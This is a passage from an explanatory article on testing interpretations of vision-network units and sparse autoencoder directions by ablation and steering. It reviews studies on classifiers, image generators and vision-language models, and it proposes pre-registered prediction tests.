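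Bolei Zhou and colleagues replied in the same year that overall accuracy can hide large effects on individual classes. Suppose a network has 1,000 equally common classes, and deleting one unit reduces its accuracy on huskies from 80% to 40%. If the other classes are unaffected, overall accuracy falls by only 0.04 percentage points. A unit whose deletion lowers accuracy on every class by 0.1 points would look more important, although nobody could say what it was for.

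The two findings are compatible. Morcos and colleagues' result is evidence against the view that a network's accuracy depends mainly on its readable units. But a reading such as "dog fur" implies that changing the unit should affect how the network classifies dogs, and overall accuracy barely tests that.

In 2020, Bau and colleagues removed and activated units in image generators as well as classifiers. A generator makes the test easier to judge because its output is a picture, which shows much more of what has changed than a classifier's scores do. If a set of units represents trees, switching it off should remove the trees from a generated scene and leave the buildings unchanged.

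### Switching on a direction over a blank image

Research has since moved from units to the directions that sparse autoencoders find. Samuel Stevens and colleagues (2025) argued in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* that a reading needs more evidence than a coherent set of images that most strongly activate the feature. They tested readings by editing directions in vision models and measuring the effects.

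Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, produced readings by changing the features. They studied Gemma 3 and InternVL3, in which a language model receives the output of an image network. They gave the image network a plain white picture, added one of 8,192 dictionary directions at every position in a middle layer, and prompted the language model to describe the picture. The description, for example of thin, tangled branches, became the reading for that direction.

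They compared these descriptions with ones based on the five photographs that activated the direction most. To score a description, they had an image generator draw pictures from it. The score is the probability that such a picture activates the direction more than a random photograph does, so the score expected by chance is 0.5.

| Source of the description | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering over a white picture | 0.675 | 0.655 |
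| Top photographs with heat maps | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Top photographs and steering together | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone produced worse descriptions than photographs did, but adding it to the photographs improved the descriptions. The descriptions were much worse when Ferrando and colleagues replaced the direction with a random one of the same length or with another feature's direction, so the steering descriptions do contain information about the particular direction. They also improved as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion weights, which suggests that some of the failures came from the language model rather than the direction.

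The experiment reverses the usual test by checking whether the effect of changing a feature predicts what activates it. The scores suggest that the two are related, though far from perfectly. Descriptions based on photographs also tended to score higher when they resembled the steering description for the same direction, so agreement between the two descriptions is a useful sign that a reading is right.

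Steering may also avoid some mistakes caused by context. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 directions on which the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active regions. For InternVL3, steering described 125 directions as background that the descriptions based on photographs with heat maps called animals. But the number fell to 19 when the researchers hid the inactive parts of the photographs, which is a simpler remedy than steering.

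A language model's description of a direction is also limited evidence of what the direction represents, because the model will produce a description even when no words fit. Adding a direction everywhere in the picture may create activations that no photograph would produce, especially if the feature normally occupies one small spot.

### Blurring an aircraft and removing a direction

A region of an image can matter to a network's answer even if a feature that is active there does not. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested both regions and features in a ConvNeXt classifier that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma chose eight directions that looked readable from a dictionary of 8,192 for the classifier's last feature layer, including ones for landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's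 wings.

For each direction, Sharma took the 50 image patches that activated it most. In one experiment, Sharma blurred the area around each patch (up to nine of the image's 49 positions). In another, Sharma left the image unchanged and set the direction's activation to 0 at every position.

| Change | Average fall in the correct class's score | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the area where the direction is active | 4.503 | 22.0% |
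| Blur a random area of the same image | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Remove the direction | 0.098 | 0% |
| Remove a random direction | 0.000 | 0% |

The directions pointed to parts of the image that the classifier needed, but removing the directions hardly affected its answers. Blurring the landing gear removes every feature in that area, including any the dictionary missed, so blurring cannot show that the chosen direction carries the evidence. Only a small part of the network comes after this layer, so the effects of removing several directions should roughly add up. If they do, about 46 directions with the average effect would be needed to match the fall from blurring.

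The absence of changed answers is only limited evidence about the effect of removing a direction. The larger blur reduced the correct class's lead over its closest rival by an average of 4.9, yet 78% of the answers stayed the same, evidently because most of these images had a large lead to begin with. Removing a direction reduced the lead by an average of only 0.11, which was very unlikely to change an answer.

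The score changes give the readings some support. Removing a direction for wing and engine areas, whose 50 top patches all showed Boeing 747s, reduced the correct class's lead by 0.35, the largest effect of the eight. But the random control is weak, because a direction drawn from 8,192 is probably inactive on most images, and removing it from those images changes nothing. A fairer control would remove another direction that was equally active on the same image.

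Sharma concludes that the classifier uses evidence spread over many directions and places, and suggests removing groups of related directions. The experiment covered only eight hand-picked directions in one dictionary, so it cannot show how often readable directions have effects of their own.

### When another dictionary gives a different effect

The effect of removing a direction may also depend on the dictionary it comes from. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting weights. Li sampled 128 directions from each dictionary and paired each direction with one in each of the other four, choosing the pairs so that the directions agreed as closely as possible overall.

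Li then removed one direction, recorded the change in the image network's output, and did the same for its counterpart. The error is

ε = Σ ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ ‖δ₁‖²

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the two changes and the sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, a limit that Li set before running the main tests. If the second removal has the same kind of effect at half the size, ε is exactly 0.25 and the pair just passes.

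| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions in each dictionary | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Directions active at one position, on average | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs that pass | 12% | 41% | 70% |
| Directions that pass in all four other dictionaries | 8% | 33% | 58% |

None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second dictionary had random directions, and none passed when Li kept the trained dictionaries but shuffled the partners. Many directions therefore have effects that recur across training runs, but most directions in the middle of DINOv2 do not.

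A smaller share of pairs seems to pass when the dictionaries are larger. In a preliminary test on layer 11 of DINOv2, 41% of pairs passed with 6,144 directions, compared with 70% with 3,072. Splitting may explain some of the failures, if larger dictionaries cut continuous features into smaller pieces and each training run cuts them in different places. It is unlikely to explain most of them, because allowing several directions to stand in for one raised the number of passing pairs only slightly. Li also trained each dictionary on only 4,000 images, and more data might make the dictionaries more consistent.

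Two directions can point the same way and still have different effects, because they can be active in different parts of an image. Li measured how much two removals differ at the layer itself with

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ measures how closely their activations agree across positions, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions are identical and equally strong, c and r are both 1. If ρ is then 0.8, the layer error is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, which is over the limit.

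In the three settings, this measure predicted the result wrongly for only 23 to 34 of 2,560 pairs, although Li added it after seeing the main results. One of its mistakes persisted on new images. The two removals were similar at the layer, with an error of 0.178, but the later layers increased the difference to 0.451. Researchers therefore still have to run the rest of the network to find the final effect of a change.

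None of these tests involves a person reading a direction. Li tried to check whether directions kept their meaning across dictionaries, but more than nine in ten matched no object category well enough to be named. A direction can have the same effect in five dictionaries and still be unreadable. But if removing "dog fur" has different effects in two dictionaries, a reading of the direction in one may describe that dictionary more than the network.

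### Predictions written down beforehand

A decisive experiment would make people commit to predictions before anyone changed the network. Take a feature whose top photographs all show golden retrievers. One person reads it as dog fur and another as brown texture. Each predicts how removing it will change four class scores:

| Class | "Dog fur" predicts | "Brown texture" predicts | Measured change |
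|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever | −1 | −1 | −1.0 |
| Husky | −1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Wooden spoon | 0 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

With these invented numbers, the squared errors total 1.28 for "dog fur" and 0.08 for "brown texture". Both readings fit the top photographs and predict the fall for golden retrievers, so only the husky and the spoon can be used to distinguish them. Testing a reading only on the class it names is therefore not enough.

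Researchers would need to choose units and directions at random and compare how well each reading scores against alternatives, including readings written for other features. They should also test replacing a unit's activation with its average as well as with 0. If a unit's activation is close to 5 on every photograph, setting it to 0 puts the network in a state it was not trained to handle, and any drop in performance may have little to do with the unit's meaning. For dictionary directions, they should repeat the test with a second dictionary and with groups of related directions.

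Researchers could then test whether networks rely on unrecognised patterns. They would remove all the features whose readings had passed, and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing equally active features whose readings had failed. If the network still classified most photographs correctly without the readable features but not without the others, it would be relying mainly on features that nobody had managed to read.
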